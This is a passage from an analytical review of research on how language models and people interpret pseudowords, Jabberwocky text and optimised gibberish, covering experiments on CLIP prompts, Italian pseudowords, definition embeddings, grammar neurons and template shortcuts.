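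Random characters can't help by describing the class, since "jmhj" appears with both waffles and dogs. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging. The embedding of "A photo of a waffle." reflects both the class name and the peculiarities of that text. Averaging over 30 different additions partly cancels out the peculiarities but keeps the contribution of "waffle".

Adding random noise directly to CLIP's embeddings did not produce the same benefit. This makes sense because averaging embeddings with noise centred on the original roughly recovers the original. A random string instead changes how the encoder processes the class name, so the average can shift to a better embedding.

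The meaning of the text after the class name affects CLIP's accuracy. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of the plain class name. Adding the general category of the classes, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle.", raised accuracy to 58.96%, more than the detailed descriptions did. The category helps with ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could be a dog or an athlete. The written descriptions also changed more of CLIP's individual answers than random strings did, even where overall accuracy was similar. Combining random strings, descriptions and categories gave the highest accuracy, 60.21%.

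Later work has tried to separate the benefit of meaning from that of averaging. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) reports that descriptions distinguishing a class from similar ones give better accuracy than the random method. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean the descriptions are more meaningful, and proposes other measures of their quality.

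A more direct test is to remove the class name, which *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) recommends. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that accuracy collapses when CLIP has only descriptions that a language model wrote from the class names. Choosing descriptions that fit sample pictures restores much of the lost accuracy, so meaningful text can help if it matches what the pictures show. Random characters would fail this test because, without the class names, every class would have the same text and CLIP would have no basis for choosing between them.

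## Whether language models interpret invented words as people do

Embeddings show which inputs a model treats as similar. Testing whether people treat them the same way requires data on how people interpret invented words. In earlier experiments, people took longer to decide that a pseudoword was not a real word if they had just seen a real word that fastText, the letter-group model, places near it. In *On humans' (explicit) intuitions about the meaning of novel words*, Gatti, Rodio and colleagues (2024) asked whether people also have conscious intuitions about what pseudowords mean.

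### Two experiments in Italian

Each of their two experiments had 60 native speakers of Italian and 50 items. In the first experiment, participants saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. For "zuffa" (a scuffle), the options were "umalo" and "tallarni". In the second, they saw a pseudoword, such as "troganerio", and chose between two real words, in this case "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (councillor). They had no time limit.

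A program used fastText to compare 15,000 common Italian nouns and adjectives with 1,121 pseudowords, then built items in which one option had a cosine similarity to the target of 0.20 to 0.44. The other option's similarity was at most 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. FastText therefore predicted an answer to every item before anyone had responded. The researchers also balanced the options for length and for spelling distance from the target, and excluded pseudowords with recognisable suffixes.

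People chose the option that fastText predicted 66% of the time in the first experiment and 58% in the second, both significantly above chance. They chose it more often when fastText's two similarity scores differed more.

Similar-looking words explain part of this. When Gatti and colleagues represented each pseudoword by the average vector of the five real words closest to it in spelling, the predictions matched people's choices 60% of the time in the first experiment but no more often than chance in the second.

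Versions of fastText trained on Finnish and Basque matched people's choices only 50% to 55% of the time, not significantly more than chance. The researchers conclude that people were using patterns specific to Italian, not sound symbolism that holds across languages. But the Finnish model probably has a poor vector for "zuffa", so even if sound symbolism had influenced people, the model could have failed to match their choices. Giving it the Finnish word for "scuffle" would have been a fairer control.

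### How much people agree with each other

Chen and colleagues, who later gave the same items to language models, first measured how divided people were. If pᵢ is the share of participants who chose the left-hand option on item i, the entropy of their answers is

Hᵢ = −[pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)]

The entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 bit if the participants split evenly. It averaged 0.867 bits in the first experiment and 0.866 in the second, each equivalent to a split of about 71% to 29%. The most one-sided items had entropies of 0.290 and 0.414, or majorities of about 95% and 92%.

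To find out whether such divided answers were more than noise, Chen and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, calculated each half's preferences on all 50 items, and correlated the two sets of preferences. They repeated this 1,000 times. Because smaller groups give noisier results, they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the correlation r for groups of the original size:

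corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

The median corrected correlations were 0.847 and 0.900, compared with about zero for shuffled answers. People can therefore disagree in stable proportions. If 71% of one group prefer an option, roughly 71% of another group probably will too.

These splits also limit how well any model can predict individual answers. On an item with a 71% majority, a model that always picks the more popular option matches 71% of answers. Realistic accuracy therefore ranges from 50% for guessing to about 70%. By that standard, fastText did very well in the first experiment. In the second, it failed to predict much of what people agreed on, although their preferences were at least as stable as in the first.

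### Five language models take the test

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two reasoning models (o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1), and Minerva-7B, a smaller model trained from scratch with Italian as a primary language. They asked every question in Italian and told the models to reply with only the chosen option. One version of the prompt described the task, and the other also told the model to answer as a native Italian speaker aged 19 to 34.

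Each model answered every item three times with each prompt. The researchers compared its majority answer to each item with every participant's answer. The table gives the estimated rates of agreement, with the plain prompt first and the native-speaker prompt second. An asterisk marks rates significantly above 50%.

| Model | Choosing between two pseudowords | Choosing between two real words |
|---|---|---|
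| GPT-4o | 50.2% / 53.8% | 56.4% / 59.7%* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3% / 52.2% | 58.9%* / 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% / 52.8% | 55.5% / 58.3%* |
| o4-mini | 56.1% / 54.2% | 57.8%* / 58.5%* |
| Minerva-7B | 58.8%* / 54.8% | 50.7% / 44.3% |
| fastText | 66.3%* | 58.1%* |

When the language models chose between two pseudowords, only one of their ten results, Minerva's 58.8%, was significant. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Minerva's result also fell to 57.2%, just short of significance, when the researchers used only the 35 items that all five models had answered validly.

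The models did better when the options were real words, and the best of them slightly outperformed fastText. Chen and colleagues suggest that familiar words gave the models an additional cue. The native-speaker prompt had no consistent effect.

Part of the problem is that the models often contradicted themselves between runs. GPT-4o's 32% rate of unanimous answers, for example, came from the first experiment with the plain prompt. Suppose that it leaned the same way as most people on every item but gave that answer only 65% of the time. Its three answers would then be unanimous for

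0.65³ + 0.35³ ≈ 32%

of the items, as observed. Its majority answer would be the popular one 72% of the time. With a typical split of 71% to 29% among people, its agreement with individuals would be

0.72 × 0.71 + 0.28 × 0.29 ≈ 59%

Inconsistency alone could make GPT-4o score well below fastText, which always gives the same answer. But it can't explain the result with the native-speaker prompt, where GPT-4o was unanimous on 60% of the items and agreed with people only 53.8% of the time. Either it had stable preferences that differed from people's, or it tended to pick the option in one position. Chen and colleagues don't report swapping the two options between runs.

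When o4-mini chose between real words with the plain prompt, its majority answers agreed with people's significantly more often than chance. But its answers were unanimous on only 20% of the items, no more than coin tosses would produce. If its answers were really that unstable, the agreement may have been luck.

### Do the models find the same items hard?

Reasoning models produce intermediate text before they answer, and the length of that text in tokens is a rough measure of effort. Chen and colleagues compared this length with people's response times and the entropy of their answers, for both models, both prompts and both experiments.

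Only three of the 16 correlations were significant, all for o4-mini. In the first experiment, it used more tokens with the plain prompt on items that took people longer (a correlation of 0.28). In the second experiment, it used more tokens on items people disagreed on more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 for the two prompts. The largest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 had no significant correlations.

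This is limited evidence that the models and people find different items hard, because each correlation was calculated from only 50 items. The split-half test checked whether people's preferences were stable, but not whether the entropies were, so it is unclear how reliably entropy measures difficulty.

### Tokens or training data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely lack people's sensitivity to the parts of words. They offer two explanations, which they call speculative. The first is tokenization. Unlike fastText, a language model receives only one split of a pseudoword. That split may preserve a meaningful ending, as in "mesetta", or nothing useful, as in "silargloipe".

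If this explanation is right, GPT-4o should agree with people more often on items like "mesetta" than on items like "silargloipe". The study does not report that comparison. "Mesetta" is also a surprising example, because Gatti and colleagues say they excluded recognisable suffixes. If most items had no such endings, a tokenizer had few useful pieces to preserve.

The second explanation is that models trained mainly on English have seen too little Italian. Minerva's result in the first experiment fits this, although it is fragile. Repeating the test with English pseudowords would help distinguish the two explanations, because the models have seen much more English but would still split each pseudoword in only one way.

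Chen and colleagues tested the models' sensitivity more directly by examining whether agreement with people increased with the gap between fastText's two similarities. The increase was significant only for DeepSeek-R1 in the second experiment. But the estimates for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in that experiment were 0.22 and 0.19, not far below fastText's 0.27. With only 50 items, these non-significant results don't show that the models ignored the cue.

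The selection of items also favours fastText. Every item contains a pair of options between which fastText has a clear preference, while a language model might have clear preferences about other pseudowords. People had no part in choosing the items, so the selection can't explain why they agreed with fastText, but 66.3% may overstate fastText's advantage on pseudowords in general. A fairer comparison would take half the items from fastText and half from a language model's embeddings, then see which half people agreed with more.

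The five models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and are well behind the best models of October 2026. No retest with newer models appears to have been published. People and language models also seem to differ in how they extend the grammar of new words. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people, unlike the models, readily generalised about the form of a new verb without associating a meaning with it.

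### Definitions of pseudowords

A forced choice may also fail to reveal information that a model has. In *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, de Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) had people write definitions of pseudowords and used language models only to compute embeddings, not to answer questions.

The researchers tried 18 models on existing data, chose GPT-2, a 2019 model, and registered their plan before collecting new definitions. In the main study, 200 English speakers defined 400 pseudowords and 400 well-known words, with ten people defining each. The researchers averaged GPT-2's token vectors to get one embedding for each pseudoword and one for each definition. They removed each pseudoword from its own definitions so that repeating it could not raise the similarity between the two embeddings.

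For each definition, a program then ranked all 400 pseudowords by cosine similarity. The table shows how often the right one came near the top, with real words for comparison.

| Position of the right item | Pseudowords | Real words | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55% | 5.60% | 0.25% |
| Top 10 | 4.07% | 21.67% | 2.5% |
| Top 20 | 7.76% | 30.63% | 5% |

The right pseudoword ranked first for only about one definition in 180, about twice the rate expected by chance. On average, a pseudoword was only 0.008 more similar to its own definitions than to the others. However, the measure is crude, since GPT-2 ranked the right word first for only 5.6% of the definitions of real words. A better encoder might reveal a stronger connection.

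In a second test, which did not use embeddings of the pseudowords, de Varda and colleagues found that definitions of the same pseudoword were more similar to each other than to definitions of different pseudowords. People therefore partly share their interpretations, and the ranking shows that GPT-2's embeddings reflect some of what they share.

The individual definitions varied widely. One person thought a "skeb" was a small bug, and another thought it was a Viking weapon. The closest definition of "groanfuls" was "a cry of pain", with a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.40 for a definition that described a group of teenagers.

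"Groanfuls" contains "groan", so its meaning comes from a real word. De Varda and colleagues repeated the analysis without four pseudowords that readers could divide into real words, such as "punstack", and the result held. But they kept "groanfuls" and "swimacks", which were among the five pseudowords with the closest definitions, so their study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if none of the pseudowords contained recognisable words.

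They also found that definitions were closer for longer pseudowords and for those with a separate "s" token. They suggest that people read the "s" as a plural, much as Chu and colleagues suggested for CharacterBERT.

### Words invented by GPT-4

Language models do much better with words invented to suggest a meaning. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to imagine a South American tribe whose language relies heavily on sound symbolism. For each of 68 meanings, GPT-4 first described a suitable sound and then invented a word. For "movement", it chose long, gliding vowels and invented "Looana". The researchers made one list of words with prompts in Czech and another with prompts in German.

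They then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two words in their own language and two invented words, and asked them to match the pairs. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, but with instructions to think about the sound of each word before answering. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| List | Czech speakers | German speakers | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from Czech prompts | 66.7% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
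| Words from German prompts | 65.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 82.2% |

In an earlier study with the same method, Czech speakers matched 57.3% of Turkish words, 60.0% of Japanese words and 60.9% of Hindi words. The words GPT-4 invented were therefore easier to guess than ordinary words from languages unrelated or only distantly related to Czech. Claude's results also show that a model could guess the words without having invented them.

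Cues other than sound symbolism explain part of this. Both people and models did better when the longer invented word corresponded to the longer Czech or German word, and length was often the most useful cue for the models. For instance, GPT-4 matched "éró" with the Czech word for "again" on the grounds that both are short. Similarity in sound to the Czech or German word usually helped as well.

Marklová and colleagues argue that other cues must also have contributed, because their statistical model predicted high accuracy even after accounting for the known ones. But they had standardised the cues, so this prediction is for a trial with an average match in length, not one where length gives no help. A clearer test would use invented words of the same length.

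The models were more accurate than people, but the two groups did not always do well on the same words. GPT-4's accuracy across words correlated with Claude's at about 0.7. The correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and most were around 0.34. Czech and German speakers were somewhat closer to each other, at 0.46 and 0.55. The models may therefore have picked up on cues that people missed.

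Their explanations don't show which cues these were. GPT-4 invented "Sheteshee" for "eastern" to evoke birdsong and the quiet of dawn, but when guessing the word's meaning, it gave other reasons, such as that it sounded exotic. Both models also made factual errors, such as wrong syllable counts.

### Do the results conflict?

The three studies count different things as success.

| Study | Where the pseudowords came from | What counted as success |
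|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A pseudoword generator, with items selected by fastText | The model gives the same answer as an individual person |
| de Varda and colleagues | A researchers' list of English-like strings | A person's definition lies close to the pseudoword in GPT-2's embeddings |
| Marklová and colleagues | GPT-4, which invented a word for each meaning | A person or model recovers the intended meaning |

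The results are compatible because GPT-4 created its words to suggest particular meanings, whereas the Italian items had no obvious cues. A model could easily succeed with the first kind and fail with the second. A model can also identify the meanings GPT-4 gave its words without matching people's intuitions, as the modest correlations across words show.

The experiments also differed in size. De Varda and colleagues could detect a tiny effect because they compared each of 4,000 definitions with 400 pseudowords, making 1.6 million pairs. The first Italian experiment had only 50 items, so even o4-mini's 56.1% agreement was not statistically significant. The models could have had a weak sensitivity like GPT-2's that the test was too small to detect.

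The instruction to think before answering is less likely to explain the difference. The two reasoning models in the Italian test also produced intermediate text, but neither agreed with people significantly more often than chance when both options were pseudowords.

Testing one model with both embeddings and forced choices would show whether its answers fail to reflect what it represents internally. Minerva would suit this test because Chen and colleagues ran it on their own hardware, where they could access its internal vectors. They could compute whether its embedding of "zuffa" is closer to that of "umalo" or "tallarni", and do the same for the other items. If the embeddings matched people's preferences but Minerva's answers did not, the problem would lie in how the model turns its representations into a choice.

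## How much meaning grammar and context supply

The people and models that chose between "umalo" and "tallarni" saw each pseudoword with almost no context. Readers usually meet a new word in a sentence, which can greatly narrow its meaning. By itself, "he lorped it on the molp" could mean that he put, hung or stacked something somewhere. If the speaker has just said that there was nowhere else to leave the car, "lorped" almost certainly means "parked".

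That example comes from Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. The real words "leave" and "car" provide most of the clues to its meaning. The study tests what a language model can recover when the context is also Jabberwocky text.

### Restoring a text from its grammar

Lupyan and Yang's program split each content word into a stem and an ending, replaced the stem with a pseudoword, and put the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The program used the same pseudoword each time a word was repeated in a passage. It kept articles, pronouns, prepositions, numerals, punctuation, capital letters and most auxiliary verbs.

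The pseudowords resembled few English words, and the prompt instructed the models to ignore any resemblance, so pieces of real words should have helped very little. The prompt also asked for specific guesses instead of placeholders such as "something".

The main test used 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. Lupyan and Yang tried several OpenAI, Google and open models. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, could not do the task, and chat models without reasoning did it badly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. The main results come from GPT-5.1.

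A passage about American law shows which clues survive. It begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint."

| What remains | What a reader can infer | Original |
|---|---|---|
| In the Staught Splunk | A place with a two-word name | In the United States |
| has phlol over | One thing outranks or controls another | has priority over |
| sprarb phlaint, strith phlaint | Two kinds of the same thing | federal law, state law |
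| is whoaped, is glorked | Each kind meets its own fate when they clash | is invalidated, is followed |
| knelveed Splisk from gwiveing | Somebody stopped a named party from doing something | barred Massachusetts from enforcing |

Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. It then gave an example about labels, as the original did, but wrote about cigarettes instead of medical devices.

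Grammar alone does not determine this translation, because "is whoaped" and "is glorked" could just as well mean "is upheld" and "is struck down". To choose correctly, the model has to combine "has phlol over" with the knowledge that federal law outranks state law.

### Scores and missing clues

To score a translation, Lupyan and Yang computed the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original text. A vague translation might resemble any text of the same genre, so they also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from that genre. The difference measures how specific the translation is:

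specificity = cos(translation, its original) − cos(translation, random original)

Similarity averaged 0.59 for the right original and 0.43 for a random one, a specificity of 0.16. Individual passages scored between 0.34 and 0.99, and podcasts were harder than fiction or screenplays.

Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. One sentence described an old mare grazing in a small pasture. When GPT-5.1 saw only the Jabberwocky version, it wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, and the similarity was 0.37. When it also saw the rest of the passage, its translation scored 0.64, above the study's average, but was about a young person playing by a path. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that translations with middling scores can have the right gist and wrong details, or occasionally the reverse.

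They then removed different clues from the 150 passages.

| Version of the text | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content-word stem becomes "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard Jabberwocky text | 0.589 |
| No punctuation except full stops | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also become pseudowords | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also become pseudowords | 0.499 |
| No capital letters or numerals | 0.476 |

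Removing capital letters and numerals caused the biggest drop, about 70% of the specificity if the baseline for random originals stayed at 0.43. Capital letters show which pseudowords are names, and numerals are real content that the standard procedure leaves in place. Lupyan and Yang removed both together, so their results don't show which mattered more. Prepositions also mattered, as expected if phrases such as "has phlol over" help identify relationships.

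The most informative result is for "BLANK", which hides the repetition of words. In standard Jabberwocky text, a reader can see that "phlaint" appears repeatedly and work out what its uses have in common. Without that clue, the average score barely changed, but scores varied more, as some passages became unrecognisable and others became easier to restore. Repetition may have helped with some passages, while misleading pseudowords made others harder to restore.

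Scores for single words also suggest that GPT-5.1 guessed a good deal. It did better on words that are frequent in English, and the ten words it translated best included "think", "know", "want" and "tell". A model that filled gaps with common words would do well on the same words.

### Could the model have memorised the text?

Some of the passages were certainly in the training data. GPT-5.1 restored the opening of *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, including the family name Pirrip, which it could not have inferred from grammar. Lupyan and Yang object that recognising a book so heavily disguised is more than parroting. That is fair, but the model still recognised a known text, which is little evidence of how it would interpret an unknown one.

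Near-perfect recall can't explain the mean of 0.59, because *Great Expectations* was the only passage the model recovered completely. Excluding it would lower the mean by only about 0.003. Partial memories of other passages are harder to rule out.

Lupyan and Yang therefore compared nine pairs of passages, with both passages in a pair on the same topic. One came from a source the model had seen in training, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The familiar passages averaged 0.69 and the new ones 0.61. Lupyan and Yang call the difference unreliable, but it is half as large as the specificity in the main test, and nine pairs are too few to rule out a real difference.

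The significance test also contains an error. The t-value is given as 0.11 for a difference of 0.08. Since a t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error would have to be about 0.73, which is impossible for nine pairs of scores between 0 and 1.

Another problem is that training data can cover a text's subject even when it excludes the text itself. The best translation of a new text, which scored 0.92, was of a student essay that introduced a film character called Chow Mo-wan. The Jabberwocky version changed his name to "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", but the model's translation called him Chow, evidently because its training data covered the film.

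News is a better test, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a sports report on the day it appeared. In the gibberish version, a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards". The two numbers fit an American football player's statistics, and once the model had identified the sport, "$12 proose" was easy to read as a salary of $12 million.

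The model got the topic right but much of the story wrong. It named the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. It also changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth", reversing the writer's judgement of the player. Someone who read only the translation would find it plausible and be misinformed.

### What more context adds

Restoring a single real word can change how a model interprets a whole text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a recent Reddit post that asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. Their Jabberwocky version replaced the country's name with "the Splud", and from it OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the seasoning MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers put "Netherlands" back, o3 produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef was safe to eat straight from the packet, which matched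 the original in nearly everything except the type of meat.

Nonsense sentences can also make each other easier to interpret. With no context, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe a man eating a bagel or buying a book. When the sentence appeared in a Jabberwocky version of an unpublished story, language models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original said "a second chair". Earlier in the story, a woman had done something to a "zawk" and then "thwuiffed down". People need something to sit on, so if "thwuiffed down" means "sat down", a "zawk" is more likely to be a chair, and the reverse is also true.

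To measure this effect, Lupyan and Yang gave GPT-5.1 passages one sentence at a time. Its translations improved as it received more sentences, and later sentences helped clarify earlier ones.

People can do some of this too. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults encountered a 600-word children's story in Jabberwocky English. Afterwards, 38% of them identified a "stronk", which stood for a cricket, as an insect, compared with none of those who had not encountered the story. Lupyan and Yang still think the models do far better than people can, although they have not yet established how well people do on the same passages.

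The 2001 text game *The Gostak* goes further, using an invented vocabulary throughout. Players must type commands in that vocabulary, and the game responds in it. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas asked language models without web access to translate the game's words, they failed completely. After playing for ten minutes, a model could define "dape" as a valid command, probably because the game answers failed commands with "That's not a dape I recognise."

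In the game, the model can try a word and see what happens, which gives it evidence that an ordinary passage does not. Even so, most of the 14 definitions in the study are vague. "Leil", for instance, is defined as "to interact with or trigger something", which could describe many verbs in an adventure game. The model had learned what kind of word "leil" was and where to use it, but not much about what it referred to.

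### Parts of a model that respond to structure

None of these results shows how the models use grammar. In real languages, words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) searched six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters for components that respond to this structure.

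Researchers compared how well language models judge sentences under real grammar and under invented "linear" rules, which depend only on word positions. In English, "a woman reads a chapter" is correct but "a woman reads chapter a" is not. One linear rule reverses English word order, so "chapter a reads woman a" counts as correct. Each prompt gave the model ten labelled examples of one rule, followed by a new sentence to judge. On average, the models judged English and Italian sentences more accurately under real grammar than under the linear rules.

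The researchers then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. Suppose that a neuron has the value z for a correct sentence and z′ for its incorrect partner, and that m is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. The estimated effect of swapping the values is

effect ≈ (∂m/∂z) · (z′ − z)

If m changes by 0.5 for each unit of z, and z goes from 2 to 6, the estimated effect is 2. With this shortcut, the researchers don't have to rerun the model for every neuron.

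For each rule, the researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the largest effects and measured how far the selections overlapped. Two random selections would share about 1% of their members, so the test against zero overlap is too easy to pass. Their main comparison avoids this problem. The selections for two real grammatical structures overlapped significantly more than those for a real structure and a linear rule.

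Overlap alone does not show that the neurons matter, so the researchers also ran an ablation, disabling neurons to see whether the models depended on them. They replaced each selected neuron's value with its average over many sentences, which removed its information about the current sentence. Disabling the neurons for real grammar reduced accuracy on real grammar more than disabling the same number of neurons for linear rules, and disabling random neurons reduced it least. The pattern was clear in four of the six models, but Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model did not show it, and the results for Japanese were inconsistent.

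To check whether these neurons respond only to familiar English, the researchers replaced every word with a pseudoword, including "a" and "the", which Lupyan and Yang had kept. Accuracy fell closer to chance. But the neurons for real English structures overlapped strongly with those for the corresponding Jabberwocky structures, and disabling the English neurons significantly reduced accuracy on the Jabberwocky sentences.

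This is good evidence that the components don't depend on known words. It is less clear that they respond to grammar as a linguist would define it. When even "a" is a pseudoword, the remaining clues are word order, repeated words and the ten labelled examples. The neurons might respond to patterns of order and repetition that real English sentences also contain. The models also only had to classify sentences as well formed or not, so the experiment doesn't show that the same neurons help interpret Jabberwocky sentences.

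### When grammar alone is not enough

The benchmark *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests that missing step by checking whether a model can draw the right conclusion from the form of a sentence. After a sentence such as "Anna bought Maria a gift", a model should assign a higher probability to "The one who gave the gift is Anna" than to the same sentence with "Maria". Guessing would be right half the time. On a sample of 896 items, the majority answer of three human judges was right 97% of the time.

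Oba and Sugawara repeated four parts of the test on Llama 3.1 70B with pseudowords, keeping articles and endings such as "-ed". Accuracy fell markedly in all four, to only slightly above chance. The drop was smaller for the two patterns that contain an informative preposition, as in "pulled her out of the water" and "ran into him". The other two, "bought her a gift" and "pushed her awake", express their meaning through word order alone.

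This fits Lupyan and Yang's finding that prepositions help, although the evidence is limited. Two patterns did better than two others, but the two pairs differ in more than their prepositions. Oba and Sugawara also note that earlier research on people found little effect of such words.

The two tests differ in many ways, which may explain why Llama 3.1 70B scored near chance on simple sentences while GPT-5.1 could restore a legal argument. Llama 3.1 70B is an older model without reasoning, and such models also did badly in Lupyan and Yang's study. It saw only one or two short sentences at a time, while GPT-5.1 had hundreds of tokens in which one clue could support another. Sentence structure without real words also added little to the agreement between models' embeddings.

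Recognising correct grammar also seems easier than extracting meaning from it. Oba and Sugawara followed two OLMo 2 models through training. After about 50 billion tokens, the models could solve roughly 80% of the grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, a test of whether models prefer correct sentences, but their scores on *CxMP* kept rising slowly until the end of training. A model can therefore have components that respond to sentence structure long before it can reliably identify who gave what to whom.

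### When a sentence pattern prompts the answer

Grammar can also mislead a model. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence templates, meaning sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but makes no sense, and a model still answered "France".

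To test whether models learn such shortcuts, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples. Each example linked two items, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each type of link had its own template, worded vaguely ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that the words would not reveal the type of link.

They then changed the wording in several ways. For each version, they compared the template used with a pair in training to one from another type of link. The Paris questions in the table only illustrate the changes, and the ranges cover the three model sizes.

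| Wording | Illustration | Correct with the usual template | Correct with another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53–84% | 44–63% |

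The antonyms are clear evidence of a shortcut, because they change the sentence's meaning, but the models gave the same answer almost as often as before. The models also did much worse when the same pair appeared in another template, so memory of the pair can't explain the result.

But the results with random words don't support the idea that the template alone prompts the answer. Accuracy collapsed even though the random words kept the same sequence of parts of speech, and the usual template did slightly worse than another one. The models evidently needed a fluent sentence, or at least some of its familiar words. Adam Zewe writes in MIT News that the models often gave the correct answer "even when the question was complete nonsense". That overstates the result for these fine-tuned models, and the "France" example is an unusual success.

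Shaib and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them, using instructions for classifying texts. When they replaced the instruction's words with random ones, GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 50% of the time, whether or not the template had worked for that tweet. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was correct 89% of the time with templates that had worked and 74% of the time with others.

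Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so GPT-4o clearly worked out something about the task. However, only the instruction was nonsense, so the model may have inferred the task from the text it had to classify, which was still readable. Shaib and colleagues also say they can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on these templates.

The result with antonyms resembles those from BullshitBench, where many models answer fluent questions with incoherent premises. In both cases, a question's familiar form can lead a model to give an answer that the question's words don't justify.

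### Word, frame or guess

In the restoration experiments, very little of the meaning came from the invented words. GPT-5.1 did equally well on average when "BLANK" replaced all of them, even though "BLANK" gives no clue to the original words through a hidden vocabulary, a piece of a real word or a suggestive sound. A different pseudoword in the same place would probably have received much the same translation. This is partly because Lupyan and Yang chose pseudowords that follow English spelling but closely resemble few real words. A pseudoword like "groanfuls", which contains a real word, would add some meaning of its own.

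Grammar and the words and numbers that remain form a frame, which determines who does what and how the parts of a text are related. With enough of this frame, a model can often identify the topic. It guesses the details from what such a text usually says, so its errors are plausible. For example, cigarette labels fit the legal passage as well as medical devices do, and the Eagles fit the sports report as well as the Dolphins do.

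One could separate what the grammar supplies from what the model guesses by writing pairs of passages that have the same grammar but make opposite claims, one ordinary and one surprising. The Jabberwocky versions of the two passages could be identical, so a model would have to translate both the same way. If it consistently chose the ordinary claim, that choice would have come from its expectations, not the text.

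## Gibberish found by optimisation

Lupyan and Yang chose pseudowords that would give GPT-5.1 as little help as possible, whereas optimised gibberish comes from a program that searches for strings with a strong effect on a model. A random string that made a language model write about the birth of stars would need an explanation, but the same effect is less surprising when a program has searched for a string that produces it.

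Many gibberish inputs could easily lead to a response that people would expect from only one question, because there are far more possible inputs than ways for a response to begin. The Llama tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sequences of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each sequence leads to exactly one response. There are only about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations for the first ten tokens of a response, so on average about 10⁴⁵ inputs lead to each combination. The inputs are not spread evenly, and many combinations may have none.

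If Daras and Dimakis's conjecture is right, an optimised string is much like "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Each has a real effect, but we can infer little from it about other gibberish. Daras and Dimakis found their string in a picture, whereas optimised strings come from an automated search.

Models respond quite differently to unoptimised strings. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) write in *Talking Nonsense* that language models typically answer random tokens by saying that the question doesn't make sense. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes stranger responses to short strings of mixed scripts. The models often wrote that the text was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, but then kept writing. Some invented a task, and others repeated one string until they reached the length limit. These examples were chosen to illustrate extreme behaviour,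 so they don't show how common it is.

### Matching the output of a readable prompt

To find an "evil twin" for a readable prompt, Melamed and McCabe first had a model write 100 responses to that prompt. A program then searched for a token sequence that made those responses as probable as possible. Starting from an initial sequence, it used the model's internal values to estimate which token replacements would help, tested some of them, kept the best and repeated.

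They measured how closely a twin matched the original prompt with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With P(x) for the probability of response x after the original prompt and Q(x) for its probability after the twin, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and answers "yes" 80% of the time after the original and 60% of the time after the twin. Then

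KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09

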